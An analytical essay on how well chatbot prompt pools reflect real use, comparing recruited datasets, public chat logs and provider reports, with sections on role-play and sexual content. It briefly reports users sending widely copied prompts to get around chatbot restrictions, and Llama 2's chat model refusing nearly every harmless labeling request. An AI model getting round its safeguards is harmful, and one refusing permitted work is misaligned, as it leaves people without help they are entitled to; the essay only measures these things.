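A thousand prompts from one person contain less information about what people ask than a thousand prompts from a thousand people. A programmer who writes 1,200 prompts will keep returning to programming, and will phrase requests in much the same way. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each person contributes $m$ prompts to a pool of $N$, the pool is about as informative as

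$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

prompts from separate people. Here $\rho$ measures how alike one person's prompts are, from 0 if they are no more alike than prompts from different people to 1 if they are all the same in the respect that matters.

If $\rho=0.05$, an invented value, Anthropic's 169,352 comparisons from 143 people (about 1,184 each) are equivalent to about 2,800 independent prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning pool, with 31,144 prompts at six per user, is equivalent to about 24,900. On this measure, InstructGPT's pool is almost nine times as informative about what its kind of contributor asks, even though it has less than a fifth as many prompts. More comparisons from the same 143 people would add little information, because as $m$ grows, the effective number approaches the number of people divided by $\rho$, or 2,860.

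The formula assumes that everyone contributes equally. In OpenAssistant, a small number of heavy users wrote a significant share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn readers to account for this. If $s_i$ is person $i$'s share, then $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ gives the number of equal contributors that would produce the same concentration. In a hypothetical case where ten of 13,500 volunteers wrote half of the data and the others divided the rest evenly, the data would be as concentrated as if 40 people had contributed equally. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per user limits this kind of concentration.

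When the effective number of contributors is large, a second round of recruitment from the same source would produce much the same mix of prompts, but the source may still be unrepresentative. For example, prompts from ten thousand employees of a software company would show very precisely what those employees ask, but might not reflect what other people ask.

### Does background predict what people ask?

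Recruiting different kinds of people changes the prompt mix only if they ask different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

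The team grouped the opening prompts by meaning, which placed 70 percent of them in 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. They then estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation fixed. Eleven percent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants, and people born in the United States asked more about abortion than people born in any other region.

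Contributors' backgrounds predict their prompts to some extent, but most of the effects were too small or too uncertain to detect. When Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts more finely, 84 percent of the groups had authors at least as mixed as a random draw would produce. One such group, on whether God exists, had seven religious and seven irreligious authors.

The instructions made a clearer difference. The type of conversation was significantly related to every topic except climate change. Participants who could choose freely tended to discuss popular culture, recipes and travel, while those told to be controversial tended to discuss abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict. A developer who wants to change a prompt mix may therefore have more effect by changing the instructions than by changing the contributors.

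PRISM probably understates how much people's prompts differ in ordinary use. An accountant and a nurse who are both told to discuss something controversial may well both choose abortion, though they would ask for different things at work. PRISM's topic analysis also left out occupation, the difference Ghodsi had in mind when he regretted the lack of doctors and musicians among Dolly's writers.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from their British and American samples, gave each group the model it rated highest, and looked at how the wider population rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less on average. When they drew groups of 100 from men only, the choice tended to be worse for everyone else. Participants rated answers to their own prompts,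 so these results combine differences in topic and taste without separating them.

### What quotas correct

A quota fixes how many contributors come from each country, age group or gender, and PRISM used several. Its British and American samples, of at least 300 people each, matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 separate national studies and allotted places so that Prolific's many European and North American workers would not crowd out people from other regions. Even so, Kirk and colleagues describe the full sample as skewed toward White, Western and educated people, and it includes only English speakers.

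To see why, write the share of prompts of kind $k$ in the pool as

$$p(k)=\sum_g s_g\,p(k\mid g)$$

where $s_g$ is the share of prompts that come from group $g$, and $p(k\mid g)$ is how often the recruited members of that group write prompts of kind $k$. A quota sets $s_g$. It has no effect on $p(k\mid g)$, which depends on which members of the group signed up.

Suppose people over 60 send 20 percent of a chatbot's requests and ask about health 30 percent of the time, while younger people ask about it 10 percent of the time. Health then makes up 14 percent of use. Suppose also that a recruiter uses an online work platform where only 5 percent of contributors are over 60, and that these unusually active recruits ask about health only 15 percent of the time. Health makes up 10.25 percent of this pool. A quota that raises the older group to 20 percent brings health up to 11 percent, which closes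 a fifth of the gap. In general, a quota works well when groups differ from one another and the recruits resemble the rest of their group. PRISM's modest differences between groups suggest that quotas on age, gender or region have only a limited effect on the mix of topics.

Quotas based on the number of people also don't account for how often each person uses a model, which affects the model's traffic. About 7 percent of PRISM's participants reported using language models every day, but the study asked them for the same six conversations as people who had never knowingly used one.

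A dataset built with national quotas can include people from dozens of countries and still have too few from most of them to learn much about any one. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to train separate reward models for seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The paper excluded the United States and Britain because it treated their opinions as the majority view, and dropped several other countries because they had too few participants.

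Recruitment quotas rarely include some characteristics, such as social class. *The AI Gap* (2025), a study of social class and language technology, asked 1,000 people about their housing, their occupation and their parents' education and jobs. It covers class in more detail than PRISM but geography in much less, because about 93 percent of its participants were American or British.

### A wider attempt

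Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, is a later and larger attempt at broad recruitment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, 66 percent of them in a language other than English, made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median contributor made 67 comparisons. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

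Contributors judged answers both to prompts the researchers had set and to prompts of their own, and they always wrote the follow-up turns themselves. At least ten contributors judged each of 2,582 set prompts, so their judgments can be compared directly. But the set prompts don't show what contributors would have asked, so only the self-written ones widen the prompt mix as recruitment is meant to. The added languages are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, which do not include the language of the letter-writer in Mombasa.

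Zhang and colleagues also found that recruiting more people cannot make up for a lack of variety in the model's answers. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four answers and all of them are secular, the comparison will not record a devout rater's preference for a religious one.

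This seems to happen often. The team tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and classified the answers by the values they expressed. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, four answers from one model included none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" gave much better coverage, raising the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent.

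They then trained models on PRISM's prompts to favor one set of values at a time, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the answers to choose from. With the original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their starting points about as often as chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won around 70 to 90 percent of the time. A language model both picked the preferred answers in training and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would like the new models better.

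## What large logs of chatbot conversations contain

Chat logs are attractive as prompt pools because they record what people typed for their own reasons, whereas recruited contributors write at a project's request and its instructions affect what they write. Olmo 3's developers, for example, drew on WildChat, a log of about a million conversations. But each public log comes from one website with its own group of users, and its statistics also depend on how researchers label and count the conversations.

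### Labeling a million conversations

Large chat logs contain too many conversations to read, so researchers use programs to label them. Language is relatively easy to label. A detection program picks the language that best matches each message, but the results vary with the program and the cut-off for counting a language. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where visitors try out language models. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) list 65 for the same log, but they used a different detector and counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 prompts.

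Language detectors also make mistakes on informal text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) warn that their detector often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters. They therefore recorded only whether a conversation was in English or, for Brazil, in Portuguese.

Researchers use clustering to find topics without choosing categories in advance. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100,000 English conversations, turned each prompt into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used an algorithm to sort the prompts into 20 groups. GPT-4 then described each group from the 100 prompts nearest its center. The team dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, so a request to summarize a long pasted report would not appear in the results.

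A classifier instead assigns each conversation to a category from a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations, and it labeled 61.9 percent "assisting/creative writing". The sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way. The wording of the category probably matters more, since it seems to cover both writing a novel and correcting an email.

### The unit changes the answer

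Suppose a log holds 100 conversations. In 95 of them, a user asks one question and gets one answer, and each conversation totals 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other five are role-plays, each with 40 exchanges, or turns, of 500 tokens. A turn is one user message and its reply.

| Unit | Single questions | Role-plays | Role-play share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 95 | 5 | 5% |
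| Exchanges | 95 | 200 | 68% |
| Tokens | 38,000 | 100,000 | 72% |

Which of the three shares matters for training depends on how the developer uses the log. If the developer takes only the opening prompt of each conversation, role-play makes up 5 percent of the pool. If raters compare two answers at every turn, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, it makes up 68 percent of the preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning usually averages the loss over tokens, so role-play's weight would be closer to 72 percent.

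Real logs have smaller differences of the same kind. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the WildChat conversations from Australian internet addresses. Translation accounted for 9.1 percent of them and tutoring for 5.9 percent. But translation conversations averaged 1.35 turns and tutoring conversations 3.13, so tutoring accounted for about one and a half times as many turns as translation.

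A later release of WildChat holds 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that about 95 percent of these users had a single conversation. The average is 1.8 conversations per user, with a standard deviation of 247.9. These figures imply that at least one user had more than 34,000 conversations. By the measure applied earlier to OpenAssistant, the log is as concentrated as if about 140 people had contributed equally.

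This probably overstates how much of the log comes from a few people, because WildChat identifies users by IP address, which many people can share. A heavy "user" could also be a script. In either case, a developer who samples conversations at random will draw repeatedly from the same few sources unless they cap the number of prompts per user, as OpenAI did.

### Three open logs

Zhao and colleagues measured three well-known open logs with the same tools, so the figures are comparable. The language shares are percentages of exchanges.

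| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people contributed | Shared chats through a browser extension | Used a free site for trying and comparing models | Used a free site offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per user message | 94 | 70 | 296 |
| English | 92.4% | 78.0% | 52.9% |
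| Chinese | 0.2% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Russian | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Spanish | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| All others | 7.2% | 14.4% | 19.4% |

A developer would have to replace about a quarter of the exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 39 percent of those in ShareGPT, to match WildChat's language mix. The choice of log can therefore change a prompt pool considerably, even though all three contain real conversations with chatbots.

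ShareGPT contains only conversations that someone chose to share. People probably share answers that impressed or amused them, and not dull or private ones. But that can hardly explain why Russian is nearly absent from some 330,000 exchanges. Someone may have filtered the copy that Zhao and colleagues used.

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023. Of the 20 clusters of sampled English prompts, five concerned coding and software, and these five contained most of the prompts. Two other clusters contained many near-identical prompts that followed one template, which scripts may have submitted in batches. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left such repeats in the log. They say most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models, and they warn that the log's topic shares might not match those in real-world use.

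*WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) maps conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, placing similar ones close together. LMSYS-Chat-1M had isolated groups of conversations about chemistry. WildChat had more creative writing and an isolated group of requests for text to feed into the image generator Midjourney. A script or a template that circulated online could produce groups like these, but their origin was not traced. The map shows only 1,500 conversations from each log, and Deng and colleagues recommend the tool for exploration rather than final counts.

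Zhao and colleagues hosted the WildChat chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and links to it spread on Reddit. They suggest that this attracted people who work in computing and may have inflated the number of coding questions. Yet coding made up only 6.7 percent of the English conversations they classified, compared with 13.6 percent for analysis and explanation and a much larger share for writing. I would therefore be careful about inferring what a log contains from where the chatbot was hosted.

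The terms of access may have mattered more. Anyone could use the two models for free and without an account if they agreed that their chats could be published. About 30 percent of users' IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. People there probably came to the site for a model they could not otherwise use, which would account for much of the Chinese and Russian in the log.

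Zhao and colleagues also compared datasets without categories. They trained copies of one small model on the opening prompts of different datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted prompts from the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT and OpenAssistant prompts better than any other copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. This is good evidence that WildChat covers a broad range of requests, but little evidence about their proportions, because a log can contain every kind of request in proportions very different from those in ordinary use.

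### What providers report

A company that runs a chatbot can sample all of its traffic, though it usually publishes only totals. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

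The mix changed quickly. Technical help, including programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from about 12 percent of messages to 5 percent in the year to July 2025. UNU reports that writing fell from 36 to 24 percent and seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* quotes the researchers as saying that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use.

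A category's share of requests can fall without its number of requests falling. Work messages increased over the period, but other messages increased faster. If ChatGPT's total traffic grew 2.4 times, a drop from 12 to 5 percent would leave the number of technical requests unchanged.

Some technical work also takes place outside the chat window. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page now covering July 2024 to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. The 4.2 percent figure describes what individuals type into ChatGPT, and programming's share of everything OpenAI's models are asked to do is likely higher. Whether a pool with 20 percent programming is skewed depends on whether the developer is comparing it with individuals' ChatGPT use or with all use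 of the models.

The mix of uses also depends on the provider. Karnam and colleagues note that Anthropic's study of its Claude models found broadly similar uses to OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, but more coding. They suspect this is because Claude is good at coding. People who want help with code may choose Claude, so figures for ChatGPT do not describe chatbot use in general.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active adult users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. WildChat has a similar share of English, at 53 percent of exchanges, but its largest other languages are Chinese and Russian, and Spanish makes up under 3 percent. A prompt pool drawn from WildChat would therefore have about the right share of English for ChatGPT's present users, but much of the rest would be in languages that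 don't match theirs.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts users, while Zhao and colleagues count exchanges. OpenAI assigns each user the language they use in the most messages. Someone who writes 60 messages in English and 40 in Swahili therefore counts as an English user, and the Swahili messages are not counted.

### Histories that users donated

Some researchers ask users to donate their chat histories. ChatGPT lets people download their complete history, and a study can pay them for a copy. Donors wrote most of their chats with no study in mind, unlike WildChat users, who knew before typing that their chats might become public. People with embarrassing histories can still decline, so donation does not remove self-selection.

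Karnam and colleagues collected about 138,000 conversations donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1 percent of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4 percent. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded the casual visitors who make up nearly all of WildChat's users. Donors' conversations averaged 6 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for WildChat users who met the same requirements.

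Programming was 52 percent less common in donors' conversations with GPT-4o than in those with the older GPT-3.5, and health was 33 percent more common. Individual donors also began using ChatGPT for a wider range of topics. Karnam and colleagues measured this with Shannon diversity, which is higher when a person's conversations cover more topics and are spread more evenly among them. It rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from about three equally common topics to between five and six.

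Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dated December 2022 to February 2026. Personal matters made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and the rest were divided about equally between work and coursework.

Sorting the conversations by OpenAI's own list of 24 topics gave a picture close to OpenAI's global one, with somewhat less technical help. Clustering each country's conversations separately revealed differences that don't show up under that list. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent of conversations. Current affairs was the second-largest in Nigeria, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan. In OpenAI's list, a question about symptoms and one about religious practice can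 both fall under "practical guidance", so a pool of prompts could match ChatGPT's published topic shares exactly and still lack one of these kinds of question.

All participants came from Clickworker, a platform for paid online tasks, and many were students. Advice on earning money online was among the five largest clusters in India and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suspect that recruiting through Clickworker inflated this cluster.

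Their data also show why a developer cannot adjust language and task separately. They call a conversation "doing" if the user mainly wants a task carried out and "expressing" if the user mainly shares feelings, statements or reflections. In India, 88.6 percent of the "doing" conversations were in English, but only 68.7 percent of the "expressing" ones were. A developer who kept only the English conversations would therefore unintentionally reduce the ratio of "expressing" to "doing" conversations by more than a fifth. The makers of Olmo 3 filtered WildChat this way for reinforcement learning.

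Most of this difference comes from subject matter. Within a cluster, the typical gap in language between expressive and other conversations was under one percentage point. People in India seem to use English more often for some subjects and another language more often for others, so an English-only filter mostly selects by subject.

Expressive use grew over time, and the growth came from existing users. Among 449 long-term users, its share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The size of this increase is uncertain because a human reader agreed with only 35 percent of the classifier's "expressive" labels. Many of the other conversations combined something personal with an ordinary request, such as a list of symptoms followed by a question about what a newly prescribed medicine does.

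### WildChat against OpenAI's figures

Ma and colleagues compared WildChat with OpenAI's Signals data, using the same categories for both. Their Australian sample has 37,845 conversations from April 2023 to July 2025, and their global ChatGPT figures come from an earlier edition of Signals.

| | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
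| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues labeled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four countries besides Australia, and the share related to work was 40.9 percent for Britain, 51.0 for the United States, 53.0 for Canada and 83.8 for China. All five countries, including Australia, are above the ChatGPT figure. Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT more for work than people elsewhere do, but it seems more likely that WildChat attracts work requests in general or that the labeling finds more of them. The labeling remains a possible explanation because they reused published classifier instructions without checking the labels again.

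The languages also raise doubts about how Australian the sample is. Persian is second after English, with 11.3 percent of conversations, and Yoruba is sixth, with 3.1 percent. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of a multilingual society. The mix could equally come from a few very active users, or from people abroad who connect through Australian IP addresses.

Part of the gap in practical guidance probably arises because Signals counts messages, while Ma and colleagues count conversations. Advice and tutoring tend to take several turns. If practical guidance averaged 2.6 turns per conversation and the Australian sample as a whole averaged 1.7, as the full log does, practical guidance would make up about 22 percent of turns instead of 14.7 percent. That would close roughly half of the gap with ChatGPT.

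The comparison also helps interpret the 61.9 percent figure for writing. Under OpenAI's categories, writing makes up a third of the Australian conversations and fiction only 8.5 percent, so the original figure does not mean that six in ten WildChat users wanted stories. It may not be far off for its period, though, because writing was more common in the earlier months, passing 50 percent in November 2023 and again in February and March 2024.

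### Skews that recur and skews of one site

The most consistent difference between the open logs and ordinary use is that the logs contain less everyday advice. Coding dominates LMSYS-Chat-1M, and WildChat has less practical guidance than ChatGPT even after a rough correction for units. Health is among the most common subjects in the donated histories from several countries. People may well prefer to ask about a rash or a debt in their own account rather than on a site that publishes what they type. If so, collecting more conversations from such sites will not correct the shortage.

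Too much English is nearly as common. ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the customer prompts used for InstructGPT all contain far more English than ChatGPT's current users would suggest. WildChat is the exception, probably because it drew Chinese and Russian speakers from places where OpenAI did not sell its product. None of these sources gives a figure for Swahili, so a developer who wanted to give Swahili speakers a fair share of the prompt pool would have no published target.

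The heavy share of programming, however, seems to be specific to LMSYS-Chat-1M and perhaps to Claude. Coding and mathematics together made up 12.8 percent of English conversations in the WildChat sample between April 2023 and May 2024. Technical help was about 12 percent of ChatGPT use in July 2024. The categories and units differ, but these figures give no sign that WildChat was unusually technical for its time. WildChat has a larger technical share than ChatGPT does now because ChatGPT's use changed after people wrote the WildChat prompts.

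A log can become skewed as it ages, and newer data from the same site may not correct it. Self-expression, a category that includes greetings, personal reflection and games, rose from under 10 percent of the Australian WildChat conversations through most of 2023 and 2024 to 60 percent in June 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret this as people becoming more comfortable with personal topics. But conversations labeled as greetings or small talk averaged only 1.05 turns, so some of the increase could come from visitors or programs that sent a greeting and left. Adding that month's conversations to a prompt pool would have moved it further from how people use ChatGPT.

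## Role-play and sexual content in chat logs, and models tuned on them

Estimates of role-play's share of chatbot use range from 0.4 percent of ChatGPT messages to about half of the text that open models process on one large service. In role-play, the user and the model speak as characters or act out a scene together. Some role-play is sexual, but much of it is not, and many sexual requests involve no characters, so the two need to be counted separately.

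### What the detectors flag

Researchers count sexual content with moderation classifiers, programs that score a message for categories such as sex, harassment or violence and flag it if a score passes a threshold. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and counted a conversation if the tool flagged any message in it, from the user or the model. They counted 54,427 conversations. The tool flagged 33,968 of these for sexual content (about 3.4 percent of the whole log), 21,167 for harassment and 9,499 for violence, and some fell into several categories.

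For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted single messages and used two classifiers, OpenAI's tool and the open-source Detoxify:

| Messages flagged in WildChat | From users | From the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| By Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| By OpenAI's tool | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| By at least one | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| By both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

WildChat's 10.5 percent and LMSYS-Chat-1M's 5.4 percent are not comparable, because they use different units and detectors. Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's tool alone on 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 3.08 percent of user messages there, compared with 6.05 percent in WildChat, 0.53 percent in OpenAssistant and 0.16 percent in ShareGPT. WildChat's figure is about twice LMSYS-Chat-1M's in both comparisons, but only by coincidence.

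WildChat reports in its main text that 88.5 percent of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual, which would be 5.4 percent of all user messages. Its appendix gives 5.93 percent of all user messages, or 98 percent of the flagged ones, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. Detoxify labeled 4.81 percent of messages sexually explicit, 2.95 percent obscene and 2.80 percent insulting, so the two tools probably disagree partly about swearing and insults.

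The overlap between the tools allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Applied to the two classifiers, the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{8.12\times6.05}{3.73}\approx13.2$$

percent of user messages, or 2.7 points more than the two tools found together. This assumes that every flag is correct and that the tools miss messages independently. Explicit vocabulary probably makes the same messages easy for both, in which case the true figure is higher. Wrong flags would make it lower.

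Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that OpenAI's tool had missed. They built a test of 110 messages that an earlier version had not flagged, 25 of them harmless. A newer version of the tool scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because most of the messages were ones the tool had missed, the test is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy on ordinary traffic. Using chat models as filters also carries a risk, since the chat version of Llama 2 refused nearly every request to label a message and scored zero.

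Wrong flags are harder to count. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of the flags correct. But harmless messages are so common that even a small error rate would produce many wrong flags. If OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages (a hypothetical rate), nearly one in six of its flags on WildChat users' messages would be mistakes.

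### Who asks, and which model they choose

Zhao and colleagues suspect that WildChat's anonymity attracted people who would avoid such topics on a site with accounts. That seems likely, but LMSYS-Chat-1M also came from a free site without registration, and its flag rate was half as high. ShareGPT's very low rate fits the fact that people chose which conversations to share.

A small group of users also sent many prompts meant to get around the chatbot's restrictions. Zhao and colleagues identified seven widely copied ones, which appeared 9,845 times in WildChat from at most 1,297 users, or about 0.6 percent of all users. One prompt alone appeared 3,903 times from 211 users. Such heavy use raises the flag rate without showing that many users wanted the content.

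Users also choose among models, and the differences in LMSYS-Chat-1M are large:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% |

Vicuna-33B handled 3 percent of the conversations but accounts for about 13 percent of all flagged ones. This probably has more to do with who used the model than with how willing it was to write such material. Vicuna-13B, the site's default, took nearly half of all conversations, presumably many from visitors who never picked a model, while more of Vicuna-33B's users had presumably chosen it deliberately. In conversations where a user had sent a flagged message, Vicuna-13B also gave a flagged answer 85 percent of the time, compared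 with 95 percent for Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts, so a few persistent users or scripts could also have inflated them.

A developer who selects conversations by model will therefore change the prompt mix, even if they only want better answers. Zheng and colleagues made one training set from 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Judging by the table, probably between 2 and 5 percent of those conversations had flagged prompts.

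### Why role-play estimates differ so much

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and individual users to hundreds of models. Most of the team worked at OpenRouter and the rest at the investment firm a16z. Role-play made up about 52 percent of tokens on models with publicly available weights, and programming made up 15 to 20 percent. On Chinese open models alone, the role-play share was about 33 percent.

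These shares come from a classifier applied to up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. OpenRouter ran it on about 0.25 percent of traffic, from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. Hobbyists may care more about the discount than businesses do, which would raise the share of role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues also leave unclassified requests out of most of their analyses, so the 52 percent is probably a share of labeled traffic.

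ChatGPT's 0.4 percent is a different kind of measure, the share of messages that fall under games and role-play, one of OpenAI's 24 topics. Chatterji and colleagues excluded logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of training, banned accounts, and deleted conversations. Several of these exclusions could plausibly remove a larger share of role-play than of other use.

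The categories differ too. OpenRouter's "role-play" category includes tags for adult content and writers' resources, each making up about 15 percent of it. ChatGPT's excludes fiction writing, which has its own category. Even for the same product, the definition can change the result by a factor of 35. Karnam and colleagues found that users in their donated ChatGPT histories treated the chatbot as a companion in 14.2 percent of exchanges, but that count can include someone chatting about their day, with no game or character involved.

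The choice of unit may matter even more. An app that uses a model through an API normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, and OpenRouter counts both the text sent and the text returned. In the earlier example, five long role-plays made up 72 percent of the tokens that people and models wrote, but they would make up 98 percent of the tokens processed if the history were resent each time.

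Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message per conversation. They adjusted the sample to match each day's total number of messages, but long conversations are still underrepresented within each day. If role-plays are longer than other conversations, their share of all ChatGPT messages is higher than 0.4 percent.

The table below applies these corrections with assumed lengths. A "request" is one call to a model, which in role-play is usually one user message.

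| | Open models on OpenRouter | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 52% of tokens | 0.4% of sampled messages |
| Counting only OpenRouter's role-playing games tag | 30% of tokens | 0.4% of sampled messages |
| If role-play requests have 3 times the tokens of others, and role-play conversations 5 times the messages | 13% of requests | 2.0% of messages |
| If both ratios are 10 | 4.1% of requests | 3.9% of messages |

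The second row assumes that open models have the same mix of tags as OpenRouter's role-play traffic as a whole. Units and definitions explain almost the entire gap only under the last set of assumptions, which includes a tenfold difference in tokens per request. That difference is implausible on OpenRouter, where programming requests are by far the longest and other kinds are comparatively short. With the more moderate lengths, a sixfold difference remains, which would have to come from the users, the apps they use and the models they choose.

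Comparisons within OpenRouter avoid the problem of units. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens on DeepSeek's models. On Anthropic's models, programming and technology made up over 80 percent, and role-play very little. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play partly because content filters restrict them less. Still, proprietary models handled about 42 percent of OpenRouter's role-play tokens in late 2025. Since open models carried roughly a third of all traffic, role-play must have made up roughly 16 to 19 percent of the tokens on proprietary models. Many people evidently role-play with proprietary models through apps other than ChatGPT.

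Some people use platforms built for role-play, such as Character.AI, where users write characters for others to chat with. The site claims more than 20 million active users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,468 of these characters and 2,078 Reddit posts by users. It found that the two main uses were romantic or intimate role-play that resembles romance fiction, often with a power imbalance between the characters, and building a story together in an invented setting. The study gives no share of sexual messages because the character descriptions show what creators wanted, not what happened in the chats.

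Role-play use can be heavily concentrated on a small number of characters. The median character among the 1,468 most popular had received about 28.8 million messages, compared with 796 for the median character in a random sample. A prompt pool drawn from such a platform in proportion to traffic would contain a lot of role-play but relatively few scenarios.

### Models tuned on these conversations

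Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on raw WildChat conversations from before mid-July 2023 and called the result WildLlama. Much of this data dates from a period when the chatbot's messages were flagged more often than its users' messages. That changed after OpenAI updated the chatbot's model in late June.

WildLlama averaged 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. Vicuna scored 6.13 and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 6.26. WildLlama did especially well on role-play and coding, and less well on extracting information from text. It was trained on WildChat prompts with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so comparing it with Meta's model cannot show how much of its role-play score comes from the prompts and how much from the answers.

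Vicuna is a better comparison because it learned from ShareGPT conversations, and Zhao and colleagues used its training code and settings for WildLlama. WildLlama won 31 percent of direct comparisons with Vicuna, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. WildChat's broader prompts may explain some of that advantage, but the answers in the two datasets also differed in length and in which models wrote them. The prompts don't easily explain why coding was one of WildLlama's strongest areas, since it was only a small part of WildChat.

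The result is at least mild evidence that a model can learn from a chat log with a lot of sexual content and remain useful for other work. MT-Bench does not test whether a model adds flirtation or explicit detail without being asked.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used feedback from companion chat more directly. They worked with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their chat model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made its replies bland.

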